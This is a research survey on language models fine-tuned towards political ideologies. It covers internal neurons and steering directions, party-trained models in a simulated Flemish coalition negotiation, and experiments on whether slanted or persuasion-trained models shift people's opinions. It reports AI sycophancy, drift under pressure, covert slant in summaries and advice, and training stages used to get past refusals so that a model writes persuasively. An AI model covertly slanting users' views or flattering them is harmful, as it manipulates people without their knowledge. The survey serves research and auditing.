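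One of Tam's five printed examples hardly fits the intended directions. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, the model pushed to the left called the idea a grave threat and attributed that view to Barack Obama, while the model pushed to the right pointed out that the number of seats had changed before. The internal direction may therefore control who seems to be speaking more reliably than what the speaker concludes. That would not be surprising for a probe trained on tweets, which Tam chose because they record how partisans talk.

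However, wording alone can't account for all the differences. In response to a question about the best places to move to, which didn't mention politics, Tam's model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed to the left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when pushed to the right. Tam reports that questions about cars and home energy showed no such effect. These are single examples, though, and the model's answers can vary without any push.

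Tam also tried removing the direction instead of pushing along it. A description of Bernie Sanders became neutral, but the completion about Medicare for All was still conservative. If one feature accounted for all of the model's partisanship, removing it should have neutralised both.

### Neurons that differ between left-trained and right-trained models

Steering can't show whether fine-tuning uses the same direction. Training can change many features at once, including habits tied to one format. In Paschalides and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuned models' votes on bills kept all five political positions in order, which suggests that fine-tuning does affect decisions. However, those prompts named the party of each bill's sponsor and did not ask about presidential candidates.

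More direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, a separate team led by Jiayi Zhang, whose work on topic transfer found a set of neurons shared by all six topics. These neurons are in the feed-forward layers, which process each token's information after the attention heads have gathered it. To find them, the team compared left-trained and right-trained versions of each model, calculating for every neuron

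$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\big(a_{\text{right}}(j) - a_{\text{left}}(j)\big)^2}$$

where $a(j)$ is the neuron's activity at token $j$ in each version and $T$ is the number of tokens in the responses. They did this for each of six topics and kept the 5% of neurons with the largest differences. About 4.35% of all neurons were on all six lists, and these are the "general political neurons". The remaining 0.65% or so on each list are the topic-specific ones. Six unrelated lists of that length would have had practically no neurons in common.

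These shared neurons could be the physical basis of the latent identity that Graham and colleagues propose. But the formula doesn't adjust for how active a neuron normally is, so very active neurons would tend to show large differences between any two models, even two trained on opposite opinions about chess. Comparing two such chess models would show how many of the shared neurons are related to politics.

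Freezing the shared neurons during training reduced the spread to other topics, but freezing many more of them reduced it much less. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average off-topic shift was 0.63 without freezing, 0.42 when the lists covered the top 5% of neurons, and 0.58 when they covered the top 25%. The larger frozen set contains the smaller one, so it should have reduced the shift at least as much.

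Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to general neurons being separated less precisely from topic-specific ones. Training may also have acted through other parts of the network, or the figures may vary from run to run. In any case, freezing a set of neurons does not reliably confine the change to one topic.

Copying the shared neurons' activity from a right-trained model into the starting model also moved its answers to two political questionnaires to the right, so these neurons affect opinions on many topics. However, the team had reworded the questionnaires to resemble the training questions, and the prompt still asked for a political leaning. Nobody has yet tested whether the neurons affect a neutral rewrite or a vote.

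## Party-trained models in a coalition negotiation

Most of the tests so far scored a single response. In a negotiation, a model has to hold its position for several rounds while others argue for something else. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) staged such a negotiation between models trained on the manifestos of three Flemish parties: the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld. These parties formed a government in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium, after the 2019 election. The paper lists partisan consistency under extended negotiation among its contributions, but it measures the final agreement, not how each model behaved during the negotiation.

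### From manifestos to party models

The target ideology here is a party's whole programme, which is much more specific than PoliTune's left and right positions. Van Mulders and colleagues divided each party's 2019 manifesto into passages on a single theme. The starting model, Gemma-3 27B, then turned every policy commitment into a question a citizen might ask and wrote two answers to it. The preferred answer restates the commitment in the first person, as the party would. The rejected answer either argues from an opposing ideology or avoids taking a side.

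Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers first taught the model to speak as the party instead of about it, and DPO on the pairs followed. Van Mulders and colleagues argue that after the first stage alone, the model still tends to be neutral and reverts to neutrality under pressure. However, pairs with a non-committal rejected answer can also make a model more combative without teaching it more about the programme.

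Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, offer some support for the argument about pressure. They trained Llama-3.3-70B to play historical figures, inserted one of the figure's outdated beliefs into the model's own reply, and then objected that many experts disagreed. The models defended the belief 14.2% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 62.3% of the time after a longer procedure that combined DPO with further supervised training. The two procedures also used different training material, so DPO may not explain the whole increase.

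### Four rounds through a broker

The party models present their opening positions to a broker called the *formateur*, the Belgian term for the politician who leads the formation of a government. The broker drafts an interim agreement and refines it over four rounds. Van Mulders and colleagues stopped at four because further rounds had added little in preliminary runs. They repeated the negotiation for each of 22 policy topics from the real coalition agreement, ranging from education to animal welfare.

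The largest party usually supplies the *formateur*, so the N-VA model also acted as the broker and was prompted to be neutral. It received each party's Banzhaf index, which measures a party's power by how often its votes turn a losing combination into a winning one. In initial tests, a broker without fine-tuning favoured moderate parties despite these figures, while a party-trained broker followed them. The paper gives no numbers for this comparison and does not compare the models representing the parties with ones that were not fine-tuned.

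Before each turn, a program searches the party's manifesto for up to five passages related to the discussion and adds them to the prompt as strict limits on what the model may concede. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.

### Tracing each clause to a manifesto

A different language model, Qwen3.6 27B, compared the retrieved manifesto passages, the opening positions and the final agreement. It did not read the rounds in between. It sorted each clause of the agreement into one of five classes, and the parties earned points based on these classes.

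| Class | Where the clause comes from | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A manifesto, and it reaches the agreement intact | 3 |
| Diluted | A manifesto, but it is weaker in the agreement | 2 |
| Synthesised | Competing manifesto commitments, combined into something new | 1 for each party named |
| Pipeline artifact | An opening position, but no manifesto | 0 |
| Orphan | Neither a manifesto nor an opening position | 0 |

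A party's Coalition Influence Score is its total points. Suppose an agreement on education has five clauses. N-VA has one direct and one diluted clause, CD&V has one direct clause, the fourth combines proposals from CD&V and Open Vld, and the fifth is an orphan. N-VA then scores 3 + 2 = 5, CD&V scores 3 + 1 = 4 and Open Vld scores 1, so their shares of the influence are 50%, 40% and 10%.

Van Mulders and colleagues acknowledge that the weights rank the clause types but don't measure how far apart they are. The choice of weights can still change who wins. For example, four diluted clauses (8 points) beat two direct ones (6 points), but would lose if a diluted clause earned only 1 point. The paper leaves testing other weights to future work.

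### Three simulations and the real agreement

Van Mulders and colleagues ran the whole simulation three times. Qwen also graded every clause as present, partly present or absent in the agreement that the real parties adopted in 2019. The last column of the table summarises these grades as

$$G = \frac{n_{\text{present}} + 0.5\,n_{\text{partial}}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of clauses, so that $G$ would be 1 if the real agreement contained every clause.

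| Class | Share of clauses | Present | Partly present | Absent | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 43.7% | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% | 0.33 |
| Diluted | 13.7% | 4.5% | 42.3% | 53.2% | 0.26 |
| Synthesised | 13.7% | 14.2% | 44.7% | 41.1% | 0.37 |
| Pipeline artifact | 6.8% | 5.6% | 35.2% | 59.2% | 0.23 |
| Orphan | 22.1% | 4.0% | 20.7% | 75.4% | 0.14 |
| All | 100% | 9.9% | 35.9% | 54.2% | 0.28 |

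N-VA had the most influence in all three simulations, averaging 40.0%, ahead of CD&V (31.8%) and Open Vld (28.2%). Their shares of the coalition's seats were 50.0%, 27.1% and 22.9%. The order is stable, but the set-up may have contributed to it, because the N-VA model wrote the drafts and was given the amount of power each party was supposed to have. Repeating the simulation with CD&V's model as the broker would show how much the set-up mattered.

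The paper calls the combined share of direct and diluted clauses, 57.4%, "ideological retention". This measures how much of the agreement comes from manifestos, not how many manifesto promises survived, because a promise that a party gives up completely leaves no clause to classify. A model could drop nine promises out of ten, keep the tenth intact and still get a perfect score.

The published total of 2,629 clauses probably counts each agreement twice, since Qwen classified each agreement in two passes. In the first simulation, the 390 direct clauses alone would be worth 1,170 points, but the three parties together score only 866.5. If the total is double-counted, an agreement has about 440 clauses and the paper's confidence intervals are too narrow.

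Clauses with a manifesto source matched the real agreement more often than the others, which Van Mulders and colleagues present as external validation. The paper's text reports values between 0.32 and 0.37 for all three manifesto-based classes, but its table gives 0.26 for diluted clauses, barely above pipeline artifacts. The comparison also lacks a baseline. The parties that wrote the manifestos also negotiated the real agreement, so some of their promises would match it without any simulation. Grading a random sample of manifesto promises in the same way would show what the simulated negotiation added. Gemma-3 dates from 2025, so its original training data may also have included the 2019 agreement.

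Most of the clauses graded as absent from the real agreement contain invented details, such as a target of 1.15% of national product for education. A smaller number contradict the agreement. One would strengthen Unia, Belgium's equal-opportunities body, whereas the real agreement winds down the government's involvement with it. The grading counts both kinds as absent, although a contradiction is much stronger evidence of a model's politics than a made-up percentage. No human experts have checked Qwen's labels.

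### Training or the text in the prompt

The retrieved passages come from the same manifestos as the training data. If the N-VA model still opposes forced school mergers in the fourth round, the position may come from its fine-tuned parameters or from a passage just added to its prompt. According to Van Mulders and colleagues, training supplies the persona and retrieval supplies the factual content. If so, the policy positions measured in the tracing would come largely from the retrieved text.

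*Task Matters* (2025) found signs that models kept using a passage in the prompt even after an instruction to rely on their own knowledge. In *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may pass on, amplify or suppress the ideology of a retrieved text, so retrieval does not guarantee a faithful position. Their models' answers followed the text most closely at moderate temperatures.

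Separating the effects of training and retrieval requires comparing each party's starting model and trained model, both with and without retrieval. Van Mulders and colleagues leave such comparisons to future work. A baseline without party training is feasible, since *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (2024) had simulated coalition talks with party agents defined by prompts. Researchers could also give the N-VA model passages from CD&V's manifesto. If it then argued for CD&V's policies, the passages would have influenced it more than its training did.

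An experiment without retrieval gives better evidence that training can affect positions over several turns. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) prompted agents to act as Republicans and Democrats and had them debate subjects such as climate change with a default agent, which was told only that it was American. Every agent rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10 before the debate and after each round. The partisans drifted towards the default agent's view, even in debates where it was absent. Two Republicans debating each other also became more moderate, whereas like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they debate each other.

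Taubenfeld and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on answers it had written as a Republican and repeated the debates with the same prompts. On climate change, the ratings of all three agents fell, including the Democrat's. On racism, the default agent's final rating dropped from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on the version of supervised fine-tuning, and to 0.4 when DPO followed. Training had moved the point the agents drifted towards. This could help a party-trained model in a negotiation, because its default would be the party's position, but the result doesn't show that the model would stop drifting under pressure from models with other defaults.

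### Telling compromise from drift

A party can give way in a negotiation without being inconsistent. The political philosopher Wendt defines a compromise as an arrangement that each party agrees to but regards as only second-best. *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good* adds that, in the classic case, each side sacrifices something to improve on the status quo. A party that compromises keeps its preferences and would still choose its own programme if it could, whereas in drift the preferences change. An N-VA model that accepts half of a tax cut may write the same sentence whether it is compromising or has drifted.

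The diluted class combines commitments that were already weaker in a party's opening position with those that became weaker later. The tracing method distinguishes them, but the paper reports only the combined figure. Separate figures would be useful, because weakening in an opening position can't be a response to arguments the other parties haven't made yet.

A negotiation doesn't change a model's parameters, so drift can only mean that the conversation so far has changed how the model answers. A new conversation would restore the original preferences. To detect drift, researchers have to question the model with the transcript in its prompt but keep the answers out of the negotiation. *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024) uses a suitable design with GPT-3.5 agents that represented different countries. Each agent answered a question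 in private, discussed it in a group of five and answered again in private. Of the agents that initially disagreed with the other four, 46% changed their private answer, and 88% of those adopted the group's answer.

Some of these changes would have happened anyway. In groups that were unanimous from the start, 14.5% of the agents changed their answers afterwards. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers to disputed multiple-choice questions when asked to reconsider without seeing any other agent's answer. Those questions were factual, but a test of political drift needs the same control. The party model should answer again after a conversation of similar length without opponents.

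Conciliatory language in a negotiation is a worse measure of a model's position than its private answers. In Qian's *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), models debating political and social questions reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet their chosen option was the same at the end as at the start in at least 92% of comparisons. Models were less stable in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), where only 31.5% of conversations kept the same verdict through five turns of pressure from a simulated user. Many of those models started from a neutral position, which a party-trained model should not do.

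Numerical preferences would make the distinction sharper. In the negotiation game of *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), each agent has secret scores for the options on every issue, and a minimum total. A deal is acceptable if

$$\sum_i s_i(o_i) \ge \tau$$

where $s_i(o_i)$ is the agent's score for the chosen option on issue $i$ and $\tau$ is its minimum. For a party model, researchers could ask for the scores before the first round and again after the last.

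Suppose the N-VA model gives 60 points to a stricter language test for tenants in social housing, 40 to a full tax cut and 15 to half of it, and its minimum for a deal is 50 points. It then accepts a deal with the language test and half the tax cut, worth 75 points. If its private scores are the same after the negotiation, it has compromised. If it now gives half the tax cut 40 points, it has drifted. If it instead accepts a deal with only half the tax cut, worth 15 points and so below its minimum, and its scores stay the same, it has given in without changing its preferences.

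A model's internal activity might provide a further check. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, then had scripted agents all give the same wrong capital. When they gave in, three of the four models still represented the original country internally, although nobody had mentioned it. The fourth barely did so until the researchers hid its own first answer. A country is much easier to identify inside a model than a party's position on taxes, so it is unclear whether the method would work for political preferences.

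## Whether a consistent slant makes a model more persuasive

None of the experiments so far tested whether a slanted model changes people's minds. They measured what models write, choose or vote for, and people took part only as annotators. Warnings about political manipulation often combine three claims that each need separate evidence: that a model has a slant, that the slant appears in work where nobody asked for an opinion, and that people change their minds as a result.

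The evidence for the first claim is good, at least when a prompt asks for a political view. The evidence for the second is much thinner, and includes Zhao and colleagues' two advice cases and the rewrites that Zhang slanted by steering a model without training it. An audit of ordinary products, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026), suggests the opposite. It found that browsers' summaries had less ideological slant than the original news articles and took weaker stances towards both American parties. Nobody had trained these products towards a target ideology, so the audit doesn't show what a party-trained model would do. The reduction was also much stronger for articles that favoured Republicans, and uneven toning-down could tilt a reader's news even if each summary is milder than its source.

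Researchers have tested the third claim most rigorously, because they can randomly assign people to different models. But they have mostly created the slant with a prompt, and no experiment has compared a model slanted on every task with one slanted on only a few.

### People who used partisan models

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans each talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. All three chatbots were GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers created the slant by adding hidden text to each message, so they didn't have to collect training data. The fine-tuning experiments call this kind of model a prompted baseline.

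In the opinion task, participants rated their support for two little-known policies, asked the chatbot about them and then rated them again. One was the kind conservatives tend to support, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder, and the other was the kind liberals tend to support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. On the conservative policies, Democrats moved right with the conservative chatbot and left with the liberal one, compared with Democrats who used the neutral version. The coefficient for the conservative chatbot was 0.98, which means the odds of a larger rightward change were about 2.7 times ($e^{0.98}$) as high as with the neutral chatbot.

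Republicans also became less supportive of the conservative policies after using the liberal chatbot. The conservative chatbot had no significant effect on their support, perhaps because they already agreed with its position. On the liberal policies, the conservative chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans to the right, while the liberal one had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral chatbot had moved both groups to the left, so the comparison may hide an effect of the liberal one.

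About 81% of opening messages in this task asked what the policy was, and only about 6% of participants wanted the chatbot's opinion. People can evidently pick up a position from what looks like an explanation. But the hidden text specified which side the chatbot should take on each policy, so the result shows how slanted explanations affect readers, not whether a model with a general lean would slant its explanations.

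In the budget task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They submitted a draft, discussed it with the chatbot and revised it. The table shows how many percentage points of the budget people moved to or from each service after talking to a chatbot with the opposite political slant.

| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
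| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

All but the last of these changes have confidence intervals that exclude zero. Nearly half the participants in this task asked for the chatbot's opinion, so the task provides less evidence about unrequested slant.

Fisher and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the budget conversations. The three chatbots didn't differ significantly in their use of persuasion techniques such as repetition or appeals to authority ($p = 0.07$), so a user watching for pushy language could easily have missed the slant. Their framing clearly differed, with the conservative chatbot talking about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices and the liberal one about equity and vulnerable residents.

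Writing assistants can influence people without conversing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that favoured one side changed both the posts and the opinions people gave in a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that biased autocomplete had a similar effect in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

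Search summaries had a comparable effect in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025). The 2,004 participants looked at mock results pages, and those who saw a slanted summary ended up closer to its position in their attitudes, intended behaviour and policy support than those who saw none. This is good evidence that slant in everyday tasks can influence people. But the researchers built the slant into the task they tested, so it didn't have to carry over from another task.

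### Holding a position without trying to persuade

A model trained towards an ideology would not normally be told to persuade anyone. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, came closer to this situation in an experiment with 616 people in Britain. Participants talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Two versions of the model were each told to maintain one of these positions if it was tenable, and a third had no assigned position. None was told to persuade. A control group recorded their own views without talking to a model.

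Everyone answered the question before and afterwards on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). The second column below gives the published effects, and the third gives those effects minus the effect of the version with no assigned position.

| Model's position | Shift compared with the control group | Shift compared with no assigned position |
|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | −0.96 | −0.59 |
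| None assigned | −0.37 | 0 |
| Too far | +0.38 | +0.75 |

Frantzi and colleagues conclude from the published effects that GPT-4o persuades better when its assigned position agrees with its default lean. The transcripts are consistent with this. The model introduced new evidence in 98% of the conversations where it argued "not far enough" and 88% of those where it argued "too far". With users who disagreed, it addressed their stated reasons 83% of the time when arguing "not far enough" but only 25% when arguing "too far".

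Given the last column, the opinion changes may have a simpler explanation. GPT-4o's default may move people about 0.4 points towards "not far enough", and assigning it a position may then add a shift towards that position, of roughly equal size for either side. The standard errors of the published effects run from 0.12 to 0.16, so 0.59 and 0.75 are not clearly different. Under either explanation, a default lean makes a model more persuasive for one side and less persuasive for the other, which matters for fine-tuning because training changes the default.

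The experiment used one model and one topic, and Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that good arguments may be scarcer for one side of this question. The model also showed sycophantic behaviour, such as praising users and softening disagreement, in at least 87% of conversations under every version. This behaviour was associated with higher ratings of how persuasive the model seemed, but not with opinion change. The extra validation that Zhao and colleagues measured in their Democratic models therefore doesn't imply that those models would win more people over.

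### Training a model to persuade

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages and tested the result of each stage on people. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on conspiracy web pages. They included this stage because the model otherwise refused some requests to write persuasively. The second was supervised fine-tuning on claims paired with arguments for them.

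The third stage used identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments. IPO trains toward a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers, whereas DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap.

The 835 participants, who lived in the United States, each saw ten statements. They rated each statement, spent at least 45 seconds on a text about it, and rated it again. Some statements were partisan, such as expanding the Supreme Court or banning fossil fuels, and others were nonpartisan, such as keeping the penny in circulation. The models' texts were tailored to the reader's age, politics and values, among other details, while the neutral text was only the statement itself. Each participant's score was the average change in rating across the ten statements.

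| Source of the texts | Participants | Average change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statement | 156 | 0.056 | 0.153 |
| Conspiracy training only | 164 | 0.103 | 0.251 |
| Persuasive training added | 175 | 0.178 | 0.257 |
| Preference optimization added | 176 | 0.185 | 0.247 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 | 0.202 |

The main result compares the second and third rows. Cohen's $d$ expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread between people:

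$$d = \frac{0.1784 - 0.1027}{0.254} \approx 0.30$$

The two groups' averages were three tenths of a standard deviation apart. If the scores were normally distributed, a random reader from the persuasive-training group would have moved further than a random reader from the conspiracy-only group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the training had no effect. Most of the variation in attitude change was among readers in the same group.

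The persuasion-trained model's effect is about 0.57 when measured against the neutral statement instead. That figure includes any effect of tailoring the text and of presenting an argument at all. GPT-4's texts were also tailored and presented arguments, but they were no more persuasive than the neutral statement ($d = -0.01$).

Preference optimization added almost no persuasiveness ($d = 0.03$, $p = 0.81$). Dalmiere and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the two models are equally persuasive. They also note that the preference pairs came from the same dataset as the previous training stage, so there may have been little left to learn.

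The benefit of persuasive training seemed largest among people who initially disagreed with the statements. At low initial agreement, the model with persuasive training moved readers 0.146 further than the conspiracy-only model, but at high initial agreement it moved them only 0.019 further. However, in the same analysis GPT-4 is well ahead of the neutral text at every level of initial agreement, which is hard to reconcile with their nearly identical averages, so these estimates may contain an error. The study was also not preregistered.

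Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that persuasiveness is a trainable property "orthogonal to the model's ideological biases", meaning that one can change without the other. Their experiment can't establish this because they didn't vary ideology. Every trained model went through the same conspiracy stage, and none was trained towards the left or the right.

A proper test would need left-trained and right-trained models, each with and without persuasive training, and each arguing for both sides. If persuasive training helped every model equally whichever side it argued, slant and persuasiveness would be separate properties. In Frantzi and colleagues' transcripts, GPT-4o argued more fully for the side nearer its default, which gives some reason to doubt that they are separate. The training study supports the narrower claim that a developer can make a model more persuasive without aiming at any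 political position, so a model's slant is a poor guide to its persuasive power.

In *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on political comments and replies from 16 Reddit communities, but did not measure whether its output changed readers' attitudes. Sixteen people rated replies to ten comments for credibility (how human the reply seemed) and provocativeness. With a prompt that named the post and the community, the fine-tuned model scored 3.87 out of 5 for credibility, while real replies scored 3.71. With so few raters, that gap could easily be due to chance. The most provocative replies came from the original model with the same prompt, so fine-tuning wasn't responsible for them.

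The training data mixed right-wing, left-wing and conspiracy communities, so there was no single target ideology. Pazzaglia and colleagues also treat agreement in sentiment as a measure of ideological consistency, although a left-wing and a right-wing reply can be equally angry. Their paper is inconsistent about the training, including how many times the model went through the data, and at one point lists the 7-billion-parameter model as having 43.54 billion parameters. The results give some indication of how natural such replies look, but not of whether they persuade.

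### How persuasive current models are

Newer models can be more persuasive in conversation than Dalmiere and colleagues' null result for GPT-4 suggests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader by text and rated it again. The researchers instructed the models to persuade by providing information.

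In the first two experiments combined, talking to an AI moved people 13.9 points further than chatting about a nonpolitical topic. The figure was 8.3 points for elite debaters and 6.9 for professional canvassers. The debaters included four world champions, and they were paid to prepare and could win cash prizes. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

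The AI's advantage came largely from the amount of information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and its lead over debaters who had practised against the AI disappeared. Across conditions, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This fits earlier experiments summarised in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), where factual richness mattered more than personalisation or model size.

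Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

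These figures come from models told to persuade people of a position the researchers chose. They give a rough upper range for how persuasive a slanted model might be if someone also told it to campaign. They don't measure the effect of a slanted summary or piece of advice.

### From consistency to manipulation

The argument that a consistent slant creates a risk of manipulation has five steps.

| Premise | Tested on people? |
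|---|---|
| Political training can give a model the same lean on many tasks | Not applicable, since this concerns only the model |
| The lean reaches users who didn't ask for a political view | Not with a model trained towards an ideology |
| Slanted text moves readers' opinions | Yes, with slants from prompts or prepared text |
| Small pushes in the same direction add up over many uses | No, only single sessions and their decay |
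| Users don't notice the lean, or notice it and fail to correct for it | Partly, with mixed results |

If all five premises hold, a consistently slanted model would shift its users' politics without their knowledge, and would shift them further than a model slanted on one task. The fine-tuning experiments, including those in which political shifts followed training on harmless-looking data, partly support the first premise. The second is the weakest premise about the model, and the experiments with people don't test it because the researchers supplied the slant themselves.

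Consistency matters most for the fourth premise. Suppose a person uses a model $n_t$ times for task $t$, and each use moves them by $e_t$, positive to the right and negative to the left. If the effects simply add, the total is

$$E = \sum_t n_t e_t$$

In a hypothetical month, someone asks a model for 20 summaries, 10 pieces of advice and one political opinion. If each summary and piece of advice shifts the person's views 0.1 points to the right, and the opinion shifts them 1 point, the effects add up to 4 points. If the summaries shift them left by the same amount instead, the total is zero. A small lean in routine work could therefore matter more than a strong one in the rare answers to political questions.

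No experiment has tested whether the effects add up. A second or third slanted summary may persuade less than the first, and effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. If it faded at a constant rate over ten months, about 83% of it would remain from one month to the next. If new exposure added half a point each month, the total effect would level off at $0.5/(1 - 0.83)$, or about 3 points. This only illustrates how repetition could offset decay, because real effects probably fade quickly at first and more slowly later.

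Fisher and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence for the fifth premise. Of the participants who talked to a slanted chatbot, 54% recognised the bias, and they were swayed about as much as those who didn't. This comparison is weak because the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the bias, and the groups were small. People who said they knew more about AI were somewhat less affected, but only on some measures.

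### Objections to the argument

Users may discount a source they distrust, but the results depend on what they know about it. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), 403 participants moved towards the AI's position whichever country they believed the model came from, although they moved more slowly on political topics. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the autocomplete experiments, said that neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade reduced its effect, even though nearly 96% of the chatbot's claims met the accuracy threshold.

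Perhaps people resist when they learn that a chatbot is meant to change their minds, but react little when they learn only that it leans one way. If so, disclosure would help more against a campaign's chatbot than against a general assistant with a trained slant, because the assistant has no persuasive purpose to disclose.

A uniform slant should also be easier to detect, because an auditor, journalist or user can find it with any task. If a model has five uses and is slanted on only one, an audit of one use chosen at random will miss the slant 80% of the time, and an audit of three will miss it 40% of the time. Easier detection reduces the danger of a consistent model. An inconsistent model is harder to catch, particularly if the slant is in its advice and the audit consists of a questionnaire. High cross-task consistency is therefore not a measure of danger, since a consistent model may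 do more harm per month but an inconsistent one may go on doing harm for longer.

A model that changes people's opinions may not be manipulating them. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), about 44% of participants said that a conversation with a model had changed their views on American political issues. These changes correlated with those seen in deliberative polls, where citizens receive balanced information and discuss it, so at least some of them may reflect learning, which it would be odd to call manipulation. The term fits better when the user wanted something else, could not see the slant, and would have objected to it. Accuracy doesn't settle the question, because a model can mislead with true statements if it leaves out those that support the other side.

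### What an audit would have to test

An audit that consists of a political questionnaire alone tests only the first of the three claims. To test the second, auditors would need to compare the fine-tuned model with its starting model on prompts that don't ask for a view, such as requests for a summary, an explanation of an obscure law or help with a budget. Fisher and colleagues' transcripts suggest scoring which considerations a response includes, as well as how forceful its language is.

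Auditors should also ask a model to defend opposite positions and compare how much effort it puts into each. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could favor one customer over a competing one by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Outright refusal is easy to spot, but subtler differences may be harder to notice. In the feminism experiment, GPT-4o avoided opponents' reasons on one side, and users still rated the versions as about equally persuasive. The number of checkable claims offered to each side would be a simple first measure, given how well it predicts persuasion, though it would miss differences in framing.

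User satisfaction and tests in which one model tries to persuade another are both poor substitutes for measuring people's opinions before and after they use a model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses model-to-model persuasion tests to assess the manipulation risk of new models, but it is uncertain whether the results apply to people.

Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026), in *To Manipulate or Not*, ran 480 debates between models about the cause of climate change, with opinions on a scale from 0 to 6. Models assigned to argue for natural causes moved 1.3 points away from that position on average, while their partners moved 0.5 points towards it. Partners moved almost as far when debating a neutral model, so little of the 0.5-point shift was due to persuasion. An extra instruction to manipulate had no consistent effect.

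The most informative experiment would combine the two lines of research. Researchers would train one model to lean the same way on every task and another to lean only when answering political questions. Participants would then use one of these models, or the original, for ordinary work over several weeks. Measuring their opinions at the start, at the end and some months later would show whether consistency makes a model more persuasive. Participants would have to consent to possible political influence beforehand, whereas Fisher and colleagues told theirs about the chatbots' potential bias only afterwards, when they could still withdraw.

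## Combining scores from several tasks

To run that experiment, researchers would first have to show that one model leans about equally on every task and that the other does not. They can't compare the raw results because each test has its own units. The scales also differ in direction, since a high number means right-wing on the Political Compass and left-wing on the scale that Graham and colleagues' judge used.

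### A standardized shift

One solution is to divide each shift by the variation that is normal for the test. For task $t$, let $S_t$ and $F_t$ be the average scores of the starting model and the fine-tuned model. Let $\sigma_t$ be the standard deviation of the starting model's scores over the task's items, which are its individual questions, bills or articles. The standardized shift is

$$d_t = c_t\,\frac{F_t - S_t}{\sigma_t}$$

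where $c_t$ is 1 if higher scores are closer to the target ideology and −1 if lower scores are. A positive value then always means a move towards the target.

The figures in this table are invented. Models A and B were both fine-tuned from the same starting model towards the political right. The scores are for model A, and the last two columns give the standardized shifts for both models.

| Task and scale | Starting model | Model A | $\sigma_t$ | Shift, A | Shift, B |
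|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers, 1 (left) to 5 (right) | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Ranking, correlation with the right's order | −0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Votes, share of conservative bills backed | 40% | 60% | 49 points | 0.4 | 0.5 |
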